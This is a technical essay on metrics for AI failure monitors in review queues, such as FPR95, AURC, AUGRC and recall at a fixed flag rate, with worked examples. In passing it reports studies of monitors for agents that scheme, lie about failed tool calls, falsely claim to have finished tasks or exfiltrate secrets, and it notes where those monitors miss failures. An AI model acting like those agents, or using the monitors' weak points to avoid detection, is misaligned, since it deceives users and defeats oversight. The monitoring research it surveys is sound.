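A fixed recall target suits this work because the pile of documents is finite and the usual alternative is to read all of it. The team can decide how complete the review must be and let the reading time vary, so the useful measure is the time saved. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier advice that recall shouldn't fall below 95%. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) measured an average WSS of 83% at 95% recall in simulations with the screening tool ASReview on four datasets.

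Even here, 95% is a convention. Kusa notes that lawyers searching documents for evidence commonly use 80%, and that time or money sometimes determines the target. Cohen later replaced WSS with the area under the ROC curve, arguing that different reviews need different trade-offs. Missed studies also vary in how much they would change a review's conclusions, so *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) proposes scoring them by their effect on the outcome. Few researchers do anything like this. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined 29 papers on screening with language models, and none of the five that reported workload savings accounted for the consequences of missed studies.

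### Is there a reason for 95% in oversight?

A review queue reverses the screening problem, because the number of cases reviewed each day is roughly fixed and the catch rate varies. When failures are the positive class, FPR95 fixes the catch rate at 95% and measures how much review work that would take. This is useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but not for choosing a detector for the existing reviewers.

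An operator who used the 95% threshold anyway could catch far fewer failures than the review budget allows. With A, 2,075 cases a day would enter a queue that can handle 300. If reviewers took cases in order of arrival, they would reach about 14 of the 95 escalated failures with A and about 6 with B. A threshold matched to the budget would let them reach 34 with A and 70 with B. Sorting the queue by suspicion score would also avoid the loss, but the 95% threshold would then have no effect, because the budget would determine which cases get reviewed.

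The choice of 95% also affects the ranking. A and B tie at a target of 80%, and at 70% B has the lower false-alarm rate, 2% against A's 8.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues used 90% for text and 95% for images. They rightly argue that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be valuable in practice, but they don't derive either number from the costs of errors.

The best argument for a high target is that some failures are too harmful to miss. That argument supports a target well above 95%, because a 95% target still misses 5 of the example's 100 daily failures. Catching 99% would mean flagging 84% of sound cases with A and 90% with B. At those rates, the operator might as well review everything or stop the AI from taking actions that risk such failures.

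Raising the detection rate by the last few percentage points can also add many false alarms in real detectors. *costream* (2025) tested fall detectors that use a wearable sensor. One caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour. To catch 94%, it needed a threshold that produced 3.41 an hour, or about 82 a day if the sensor is worn around the clock. Whether catching more falls is worth the extra false alarms depends on who answers the alarms.

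A lower recall target can be reasonable if missed cases can be caught later. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) accepts a recall of 80% for finding ocean waves in satellite radar images, because most of the missed scenes can be recovered when the images are next processed. This argument would apply to only some of a coding agent's failures, since others, such as deleting a directory, may be impossible to undo.

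FPR95 with failures positive also depends heavily on the failures that the detector finds hardest, and some of those may be labelling mistakes. Suppose a detector ranks every real failure above every sound case, but 10 of the 100 "failures" in the test set are mislabelled ordinary sound cases. To reach 95%, the threshold has to drop until it includes five of those ten, which takes in about 45% of all sound cases. A perfect detector therefore gets an FPR95 of about 45%, while its AUROC is still 0.95. The 95% target also loses its meaning when the test set has few failures. Kusa points out that with fewer than 20 positives, 95% recall requires finding every one.

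### Fixed points based on an alarm budget

Measuring at a fixed point is still useful. One number at one threshold is easy to understand and compare, and it describes a queue that someone could run. It can also reveal differences between strong detectors that are hard to see in an area measure such as AUROC. In the ODIN test where the baseline missed 34.7% of unfamiliar images, ODIN missed 4.3%, about an eighth as many, while AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%.

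The objection is to measuring at a 95% true positive rate in particular. Patch-matching researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own use of FPR95. *HPatches* (2017) considers it more suitable than AUROC when negatives far outnumber positives, but prefers precision-recall curves because a single point discards so much information. *Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices* (2021) calls it far from the best operating point for matching images, where negatives are numerous and false positives are harmful. Review queues also have many negatives and harmful false positives.

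Several recent papers fix the false-alarm rate instead. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compares detectors of tampering in industrial plants at false-alarm rates that control room staff could handle, including 0.1%. Blakely criticizes the area under a precision-recall curve for including "thresholds an operator would never select". In the example, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 10 false alarms a day.

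Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use 1% for monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in language models' conversations. They trained the monitors on some kinds of failure and tested them on seven others, such as scheming and lying about failed tool calls. One monitor caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but only 39% on average of the new kinds and none of the insecure code. An operator who had tuned it on familiar failures would have greatly overestimated how many new ones it would catch.

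The false-alarm rate can shift too. Feng and colleagues added a component that flags unfamiliar conversations, which raised the average catch rate on new failures to 45%. The combined monitor's threshold was meant to flag 1% of safe conversations, but the monitor flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili because the safe conversations used to set the threshold were not in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the component's training data cut this to 8%.

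*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, is set to escalate at most 5% of sound cases. This is the same operating point as FPR95 when sound cases are the positive class. In simulations, it escalated 2% to 3% of sound cases on average when the machines resembled those used for calibration. When operating conditions differed, the average rose to 4%, and one of the ten runs reached 6.1%, above the limit.

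*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether a robot should act on its monitor's alarms. A false alarm interrupts a task that would have succeeded, so above a certain false-alarm rate, acting on the alarms does more harm than good. For one monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the break-even rate was 1.0% with one robot-control model and 0.45% with another. The actual rates were about 7% with both models, and even 5% would have been too high.

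## Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

A fixed false-alarm rate controls the queue only indirectly, because the number of reviews also depends on how many failures the detector escalates. A *risk-coverage curve* accounts for workload directly by plotting selective risk (the error rate among unreviewed cases) against coverage (the share of cases left unreviewed). An operator with 300 reviews for 10,000 cases can read the curve at 97% coverage. Researchers usually report the area under the whole curve instead. Of the two example detectors, A scores better on that area, although it catches half as many failures as B with those 300 reviews.

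### Building the curve from ten cases

Suppose a detector ranks ten cases from most trusted (lowest suspicion score) to least trusted, and the fourth and ninth are failures. The curve shows the risk when only the most trusted case is let through, then the top two, and so on. Selective risk is the number of failures let through divided by the number of cases let through, and generalized risk is the same number of failures divided by all ten cases.

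| Cases let through | Coverage | Failures among them | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% to 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% | 20% |

As coverage grows, selective risk rises with each failure let through and falls with each correct case. Generalized risk never falls, because letting through another case can't remove an earlier failure.

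*AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. With *N* cases, and *R*ₖ for the selective risk when the *k* most trusted are let through:

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

The ten cases give an AURC of 0.131. Lower is better, and a detector that ranks cases at random has, on average, an AURC equal to the AI system's overall error rate.

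Part of any AURC comes from the AI system and not the detector, because a system that makes more errors leaves more of them to let through. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore proposed *excess AURC*, which subtracts the AURC of the best possible ranking:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC of the best ranking

The best ranking of the ten cases puts both failures last. Its selective risk is zero for the first eight cases, 1/9 at the ninth and 2/10 at the tenth, which gives an AURC of 0.031. Subtracting this from the detector's AURC leaves an excess of 0.100. Traub and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, note that the subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of the AI's accuracy. It also can't change the order of detectors used on the same AI system, since it lowers each one's AURC by the same amount.

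*AUGRC* is the area under the generalized risk curve. Averaging the last column of the table gives 0.09, while measuring the area under straight lines that join the points, starting from zero, gives 0.08. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses straight lines and warns that the choice of method can change a comparison. The two results differ by the error rate divided by 2*N*, so the method affects a comparison only when the systems have different error rates and the test set is small. The AUGRC values below use straight lines.

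### Reading the curve at the available staffing

To use the curve, a queue manager works out the coverage that staffing allows and reads off the risk at that point. For detectors A and B, the selective risks are:

| Reviews a day | Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.27% | 0.23% |
| 300 | 97% | 0.68% | 0.31% |
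| 100 | 99% | 0.88% | 0.75% |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The curves cross at 89.3% coverage, which corresponds to the 1,070 reviews at which the ROC curves meet.

Generalized risk is easier to convert into an incident count, because multiplying it by the day's 10,000 cases gives the number of failures that get through. At 97% coverage, that is 66 for A and 30 for B. Every escalated failure counts as stopped under both kinds of risk, unless someone redraws the curve to include the reviewer's errors.

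The manager can also start with a limit on risk and work out how many reviewers that requires. Keeping selective risk at 0.5% takes about 620 reviews a day with A and about 195 with B. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on matching molecules to mass spectrometer measurements, reports this kind of result alongside AURC. It sets a target risk, chooses a threshold meant to meet it with a stated level of confidence, and compares scores by the coverage they achieve.

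Some targets are impossible for any detector, and *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for this before comparing confidence scores. If an AI system is right on a share *p* of cases and coverage is *c*, its accuracy on the accepted cases can't exceed *p*/*c*. Of the eight small language models the paper tested on ultra-rare diseases, the best put the right diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases, so even a perfect confidence score couldn't have picked out a tenth of the cases with more than 46% accuracy. In the example, 300 reviews are enough in principle to catch all 100 failures, but with 50 reviews at least 50 failures would get through with any detector.

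### How much one failure adds to AURC

A scores better than B on both areas. Its AURC is 0.00125, compared with 0.00158 for B. Subtracting the best ranking's 0.00005 gives an excess AURC of 0.00120 for A and 0.00153 for B. A's average selective risk of 0.125% is less than a fifth of the 0.68% that an operator with 300 reviews would get.

A's advantage comes from coverages that this operator can't use. The area under A's curve is 0.00055 smaller than the area under B's below 89.3% coverage, but 0.00021 larger above it. The first difference is larger mainly because it accumulates over most of the coverage range.

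AURC also weights failures very unevenly. A failure at rank *t*, counting from the most trusted case, affects selective risk at every coverage from *t* cases upwards. It adds 1/*t* when *t* cases are let through, 1/(*t* + 1) when one more is, and so on up to 1/*N*. Its total contribution is therefore:

(1/*N*) × (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that the part in the second bracket approaches −ln(*t*/*N*) as the number of cases grows, and that these weights average 1 over all ranks. AURC is thus an error rate weighted towards trusted cases. A failure counts for more than average if it ranks in the most trusted 37%.

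For generalized risk, the same failure adds 1/*N* each time, however many cases are let through. Its contribution to AUGRC is (*N* − *t* + ½)/*N*², which falls in a straight line. With 10,000 cases, the two contributions are:

| Rank of the failure | Added to AURC (millionths) | Added to AUGRC (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most trusted) | 979 | 100 |
| 2nd | 879 | 100 |
| 5,000th | 69 | 50 |
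| 9,650th | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 9,900th | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In AURC, a failure ranked first, as the most trusted case, counts about 960 times as much as one ranked 9,900th. The low weight at rank 9,900 is reasonable, because with 300 reviews someone examines that case. But a failure at rank 9,650, which nobody reviews, weighs almost as little. Moving it to rank 9,900 would get it reviewed but lower AURC by only 2.6 millionths. Moving a failure from first to second place would lower AURC by 100 millionths, nearly 40 times as much, without changing which cases are reviewed.

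AURC is therefore least sensitive at high coverage, where a small review queue operates, and most sensitive to a few cases at low coverage. The curve is also noisiest at low coverage. If the most trusted case is a failure, selective risk starts at 100%. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) found in simulations that estimates can fail to converge as coverage approaches zero, which leaves part of the curve missing.

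One labelling mistake can then change which detector appears better. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks a sound case as a failure, and A ranks this case first while B ranks it 5,000th. A's AURC rises from 0.00125 to 0.00222 and B's from 0.00158 to 0.00165, so B now appears better, although neither the detectors nor the work they give reviewers has changed.

### From AURC to AUGRC

Jaeger and colleagues proposed AURC as the primary metric because it combines the AI system's accuracy and the detector's ranking of failures in one score. AURC falls when the AI makes fewer errors or the detector catches more of them. AUROC can mislead when a detector alters the AI it monitors, for example by requiring a different way of training it, because detectors are then compared on different sets of failures. A detector whose training makes the AI worse may earn a higher AUROC if the added failures are easy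 to spot. Reporting accuracy separately exposes this problem but leaves readers to decide how much accuracy a better ranking is worth.

Two years later, several of the same researchers rejected AURC in the paper by Traub and colleagues. They object to its use of selective risk, which divides errors by the number of accepted cases. That rate is the right figure to give a patient whose result the system has already accepted. But before anyone has chosen a threshold, they argue, the relevant quantity is generalized risk, the chance that any incoming case will end up as an undetected failure. Averaging selective risk instead produces the heavy weights on trusted failures. As a result, in a toy example with 20 predictions, a system with both lower accuracy and lower AUROC received the better AURC.

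Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled each test set 500 times, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the changes.

Their most detailed case compares two confidence scores on the CIFAR-10 photographs. DG-Res comes from a network trained to place bets, which can hold back part of its stake when unsure. MCD-PE runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how spread out the combined prediction is. DG-Res had the higher accuracy and the better AUROC, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. DG-Res made 446 errors, and just four confident ones caused the first four peaks in its selective risk curve, up to about 27% coverage. The pictures with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.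 Ranking by AUGRC instead of AURC moved DG-Res from eighth place to third, and MCD-PE from fifth to seventh.

This is persuasive evidence against using AURC as a general summary. It is weaker evidence on whether AUGRC suits a review queue, because the study compares the two areas with each other and not with performance at the high coverages a small team needs.

AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC, which Traub and colleagues derive:

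AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

where acc is the share of all cases that are sound. To see why, draw one case at random, then draw another and use its score as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the first case is a failure and gets through. If both cases are failures, which happens with probability (1 − acc)², the first is the more trusted half the time. If the first is a failure and the second is sound, which happens with probability acc × (1 − acc), the failure is the more trusted with probability 1 − AUROC.

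In the example, acc is 0.99, so detector A's AUGRC is 0.0855 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.00005, or 0.00090. Detector B's is 0.00100. Multiplying these by 10,000 cases gives an average of 9 missed failures a day for A and 10 for B, if the review budget is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10,000. Hand obtained the same average from AUROC, expressed as catches instead of misses. With the actual budget of 300 reviews, A misses 66 failures and B misses 30.

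If two detectors monitor the same AI system, acc is the same for both, so AUGRC depends only on AUROC and must rank them in the same order. Jiang and colleagues found that the formula held to within 0.00001 on their own results, and concluded that AUGRC couldn't serve as an independent check on a comparison already made with AUROC. An operator choosing a detector for an existing coding agent therefore learns nothing from AUGRC beyond what AUROC already shows.

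AUGRC is more informative when the AI systems differ, because it also depends on how often they fail. Suppose a new version of the agent makes 90 failures a day instead of 100, and B ranks them as well as before. B's AUGRC falls to 0.00089, slightly better than A's with the old version. Ten fewer failures a day therefore improve AUGRC about as much as an extra 0.01 of AUROC. Whether reviewers would value the two equally depends on which ten failures disappear, since B might already have caught a few of them.

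AUGRC corrects the worst fault of AURC, because moving a failure from first to second place in the confidence ranking now changes almost nothing. But it keeps much of AURC's insensitivity at high coverage. Moving a failure from rank 2,000 to rank 5,000 improves AUGRC by 30 millionths, although both ranks are far outside a queue of 300. Moving one from rank 9,650 to rank 9,900, where a reviewer will see it, improves AUGRC by only 2.5 millionths.

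### Areas for method development, fixed points for applications

Traub and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that areas suit method development, where researchers want to know which approach is better in general, and that fixed points suit applications, where someone has already set a limit on risk or coverage. They compare benchmarking at a single threshold to judging a medical test by its sensitivity at one specificity, which can badly mislead about the test's overall quality. Jaeger and colleagues had similarly conceded, in discussing AURC, that some uses may call for a particular range of coverage or a single point.

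The argument has some force because different systems work at very different coverages. Jiang and colleagues studied Exomiser, a program that helps diagnose rare diseases and was right about 13.3% of their ultra-rare cases. They raised accuracy to 29.0% by accepting only the tenth of cases with the widest gap between its first and second candidates. For a program like that, only the most trusted cases are worth accepting, so even AURC's heavy weighting of those cases makes some sense. A coding agent that is right 99% of the time has to run at high coverage, so no single point could represent both systems.

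An area under the curve gives some applications more weight than others. It averages over every coverage, so the range used by operators who review 300 or fewer of 10,000 cases makes up only 3% of the axis. The choice of metric also affects which methods reach those operators. Traub and colleagues used the metrics to select training settings as well as to rank finished methods, and some of the settings they selected depended on the metric. A researcher who developed A and B and kept the one with the better AUGRC would offer A to the operator. Similarly, selecting between Gao's refusal monitors by AUGRC or AUROC would have kept the version that caught fewer refusals when the false-alarm rate was capped at 10%.

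*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) contains a similar conflict. It describes a method with a low area under its risk curve as consistently safe at any coverage. But it also reports that a method can have a low area because it is best at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be worse at 80% and miss more critical cases at the coverage where it is used. This happened in one of the paper's experiments, so the claim of safety at any coverage is too strong.

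The entity-linking test by Jiang and colleagues is weaker evidence of the same problem. They matched disease names in medical text to entries in a database and compared two confidence scores. One score did better over the whole curve (an AUGRC of 0.102 against 0.113), but the other was 8.2 percentage points more accurate at 10% coverage. The uncertainty range for the accuracy difference was −0.6 to 17.5 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

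Research on methods can also use fixed points. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to decline questions they would probably get wrong. Such a model has one answer rate, so its results form a single point and there is no curve to measure the area under. In their illustration, a cautious model attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder model attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model therefore answers under 5% of all questions correctly and 0.05% wrongly, compared with 72% and 8% for the bolder model. These figures don't show which model is better at declining the questions it would get wrong, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

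Their solution is to match coverage. They take an ordinary model with a separate confidence score, adjust its threshold until it answers as often as the trained model, and compare the error rates. They also split the result into two parts: how well the model answers, and what share of the withheld answers would have been wrong. For a review queue, that second part is precision. When the AI's answers stay the same,

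selective risk = (base rate − escalation rate × precision) / coverage

so two detectors at the same coverage differ in selective risk only if they differ in precision. Detector A, with 11% precision and a 3% escalation rate, gets (1% − 0.34%) / 0.97, or 0.68%.

The split changed the interpretation of the results. A model trained to abstain had lower risk than an untrained model with a simple confidence score. But with a stronger confidence score, the untrained model withheld wrong answers about as precisely as the trained one (84.6% of withheld answers were wrong, against 84.3%, averaged over nine settings). The trained model's remaining advantage came mostly from answering better. A single area would have combined the effect of better answers with the effect of more precise withholding.

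A compromise is to take the area over a limited range of coverage. Traub and colleagues mention a partial AUGRC for cases in which some coverages are irrelevant. Between 97% and 100% coverage, the average generalized risk is 0.81% for A and 0.61% for B, which ranks the detectors correctly for an operator who can do up to 300 reviews. The exact range isn't critical here, because partial AURC favours B for any range that starts at 69% coverage or higher and ends at 100%.

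*Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) measures the area only at coverages equal to or above the AI's accuracy, because a perfect detector could remove every error without going lower. Like excess AURC, it subtracts the area of the best possible ranking. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model ViT had an excess AURC of 0.025, while three similar models had 0.041 to 0.043. Over the restricted range, all four scored between 0.0064 and 0.0066, with ConvNext, one of the other three, slightly ahead. Nearly all of ViT's apparent advantage therefore came from coverages at which a user would reject many correct answers.

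In the example, this range runs from 99% to 100% coverage, or from 100 reviews a day to none, and B also scores better over it. But the AI's error rate determines where the range starts, regardless of how many cases the staff can review. A team that could review 300 cases a day would still get a score for 100 or fewer, and two AI systems with different accuracies would get scores for different workloads.

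### AURC in 2026 and newer proposals

AURC is still widely used despite these criticisms. Zhou and colleagues called it the leading metric for systems that can decline to answer, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls it popular. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it to evaluate decisions about which cervical smears to refer to a person. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies risk-coverage curves to scientific questions. It found that six language models differed only modestly in accuracy, but that withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially at moderate coverage.

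*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports AURC along with selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. These points are more useful than an area alone, but a small review queue would require points above 90%. Detector A has lower risk than B at 50%, 70% and 80% coverage, and B's risk is only slightly lower at 90%. A reader of such a table would probably choose A, unaware that B has less than half A's risk at 97%.

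Two AURC values aren't always comparable, because implementations differ. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about detecting wrong answers from a language model's reasoning, but the original paper hadn't stated which coverages its area included. The reproduction therefore calculated the area both over the full curve and only up to 73.7% coverage. Most comparisons had the same outcome with both ranges. The original paper claimed that its signal beat every low-compute alternative. That held for one combination of model and dataset with either range, and for a second only with the shorter one.

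Other details can also change the AURC. The Pap smear study divided its data into five parts and found that the AURC computed from pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of five separate AURCs. Tied scores need a rule because an arbitrary order among them can place a failure first or last. *ShiftGuard* averages over all possible orders. Zhou and colleagues show that common estimates of AURC are biased in small samples, although the error shrinks as the sample grows.

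One newer metric, *DS-AURC*, uses two suspicion scores with separate thresholds, such as one for ordinary mistakes and one for unfamiliar inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) defines it using the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each coverage. The result can never be worse than the ordinary AURC, but it is optimistic because the best pair is chosen after the correct answers are known, while an operator has to set both thresholds beforehand.

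In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that two systems with failures at the same ranks have the same AURC, even if one makes a trivial error where the other makes a disastrous one. The same is true of AUGRC when every failure counts equally. AUGRC's definition allows failures to have different weights, but Lei and colleagues object that someone must already know the weights. They add that AUGRC gives rejected cases no value of their own, so it can't distinguish an appropriate refusal from one that sent a user elsewhere for no reason.

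Multiplying each error in AURC by its cost doesn't fully solve the problem, because the calculation still leaves out the benefit of a correct answer. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that is 10% likely to be right, where an error costs 0.1, with one that is 90% likely to be right, where an error costs 1. The expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so a cost-weighted AURC would let the first answer through before the second, even though the first is 90% likely to be wrong.

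Their own metric, *UtilityAUC*, includes that benefit and a penalty for unnecessary refusals. On a benchmark of 15,000 questions, with costs mostly estimated by language models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. Gemini still had the higher UtilityAUC, 0.82 against 0.73, mainly because it more often declined questions that had no proper answer and avoided more of the costly errors. But UtilityAUC also averages over every coverage, and it weights each rank exactly as AUGRC does. If all failures are equally costly, moving one across the boundary of a 300-review queue would change UtilityAUC as little as it changes AUGRC.

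## From error rates to the number of cases reviewers see

An operator who has chosen a threshold needs to know how many cases a day it will send to reviewers, and how many of those will be failures. Both numbers depend on how common failures are and what the operator counts as one case, as well as on the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

### The same threshold at different base rates

At one point on its curve, detector B catches 70% of failures and flags 2% of sound cases. The table applies those rates to 10,000 cases a day. The last column gives F1, a common benchmark score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, so it is high only when both are.

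| Base rate | Failures escalated | False alarms | Cases for reviewers | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 200 | 207 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 70 | 198 | 268 | 26% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 700 | 180 | 880 | 80% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 100 | 3,600 | 97% | 0.81 |

If the AI's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the queue shrinks only from 268 cases to 207, because sound cases still set off about as many false alarms. Reviewers who used to find a failure in every fourth case now find one in every thirty. Queue length is therefore poor evidence of how often the AI fails.

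If the AI gets worse and fails on 10% of cases, the same threshold sends 880 cases to a team that can review 300. The operator can raise the threshold until only 300 remain. Precision stays at 80%, since B doesn't rank cases usefully within this band, but the 300 cases include only about 240 of the day's 1,000 failures. The detector looks excellent to the reviewers, even though about 760 failures a day get through.

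The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (catch rate / false-alarm rate) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

For B at this threshold, the first ratio is 35. A base rate of 1% means 1 failure for every 99 sound cases, so the escalated cases include 35 failures for every 99 sound ones. The catch rate can't exceed 100%, so when failures are rare, high precision requires a very low false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, B would need a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, with its catch rate still at 70%, for half of its alerts to be real.

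In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0% if 2% of citations are faulty, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are fine. By the formula, it is only about twice as likely to flag a faulty citation as a good one. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the faulty citations, but their precision is below 3%.

*HALLMARK* concludes that a benchmark's ranking of tools carries over to any base rate, even though precision doesn't. This is true if each tool keeps its threshold, but the ranking can change if the operator moves the threshold to fill a fixed number of reviews. With 1,200 reviews a day and a base rate of 1%, A catches 82 failures and B catches 80. At a base rate of 10%, A catches 595 and B catches 739, because the extra failures take up more of the reviews and keep both detectors at higher thresholds, where B is stronger.

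### Why benchmarks full of failures flatter detectors

A test set in which failures are common inflates F1 along with precision. Detector B has an F1 of 0.81 when half the cases are failures and 0.38 when 1% are.

F1 can even reward a detector for flagging everything. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks monitors to read the early, innocent-looking steps of an agent's work and predict whether it will end in an unethical action. Half of the benchmark's 1,000 runs do. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas. A monitor that flags every run gets the same score, because its precision is 50% and its catch rate is 100%. If only 1% of runs ended in an unethical action, flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.02. Three models built as safety filters scored only 0.18 to 0.26, but they aren't necessarily worse than Qwen3-0.6B for a review queue, because a monitor that flags few runs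 gets a low F1 on this test even if most of its flags are right.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) convert their results to a stated base rate. They generated runs in which a coding agent goes rogue at a known step, for example by sending secrets to an outside server, and paired each with a run in which the agent does the same task honestly. The main test had 108 runs of each kind.

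| Monitor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | F1 on the test | Precision at an 8.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.95 | 60% |
| Guard with 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.65 | 8.9% |

Judged by its precision, the guard is close to useless compared with picking runs at random, which would find a rogue one 8.1% of the time. Its F1 of 0.65 makes it look mediocre but usable.

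Felicia and colleagues took the 8.1% failure rate from their larger test set, and consider it conservative compared with the rates in other benchmarks. But those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary traffic may well be much lower. At a base rate of 1%, the judge's precision would be 15%, and at 0.1% it would be under 2%.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The same judge flagged 36.4% of a second set of clean runs, compared with 5.6% of the first, and caught only 62% of the rogue runs paired with the second set. At the same 8.1% base rate, those results give a precision of 13%. Felicia and colleagues trust the first set more because, they say, the way they generated the second made its clean runs artificially hard for the judge. But an operator can't tell which set is closer to their own traffic without measuring the false-alarm rate on that traffic.

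Precision can also overstate how often a reviewer will find a problem when an alert arrives, because it counts an alert as correct if the run goes rogue at any point, even much later. The rule-based guard fired on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so a reviewer who opened the alert immediately would usually have found nothing. Only 23% of its detections came at the first rogue step or within the next three, compared with 89% for the judge. If only those alerts count as correct, the guard's precision falls from 8.9% to 2%, and the judge's from 60% to 53%.

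### Steps, tasks and repeated false alarms

An agent may take ten steps to finish one task, and a monitor that scores every step has ten chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags a share *p* of sound steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a task with *n* sound steps gets through without an alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per task is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one step in 23% of sound five-step tasks, 40% of ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step tasks. To wrongly flag only 5% of ten-step tasks, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.5% of sound steps.

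False alarms are rarely independent, because steps in the same task share the same files, instructions and odd wording. If tasks have *n* steps and each step has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from *p* to *np*, capped at 100%. It is lowest when the alarms all fall in the same few tasks and highest when they are spread across as many tasks as possible. For ten steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%, and the rate per step alone isn't enough to narrow it.

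Grouping steps into tasks also changes the base rate and the catch rate. Suppose the 10,000 daily cases are steps in 1,000 ten-step tasks, and detector B flags steps independently at its 2% threshold. If the 100 failures are in 100 different tasks, B flags about 240 tasks, and 31% of those contain a failure. If the failures are all in ten tasks, the rates per step stay the same, but B flags about 191 tasks, including all ten with failures, and 5% of those flagged contain a failure.

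The right unit depends on what an alert does. If each alert sends one tool call to a reviewer, the rate per call measures the workload. If an alert stops the agent, the share of episodes with at least one alert matters more. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to detect when an agent recruited to leak information is about to give in. With a threshold meant to halt at most one in twenty of the episodes where the agent refuses to leak, the probe flagged only 0.1% of the calls in those episodes. The threshold was so strict that the probe caught just 10 of 38 leaking episodes by the first leak. Requiring a second detector to agree didn't help, and the best pairing caught 9.

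### Catch rates when reviewers see the top 10%

*Recall at a fixed flag rate* avoids much of this conversion because it is built around workload. It is the share of all failures that are among the flagged cases, which are the ones with the highest scores. The flag rate is the same as the escalation rate. The catch rates of A and B with 300 reviews (34% and 70%) are their recalls at a flag rate of 3%.

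*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports this measure for *false success*, in which an agent tells the user it has completed a task but the system's records show it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might announce a refund it never issued. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on simulated customer-service tasks and found 616 false successes. A small classifier based on the words and phrases in a run competed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of several language-model judges.

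| Share of runs reviewed | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

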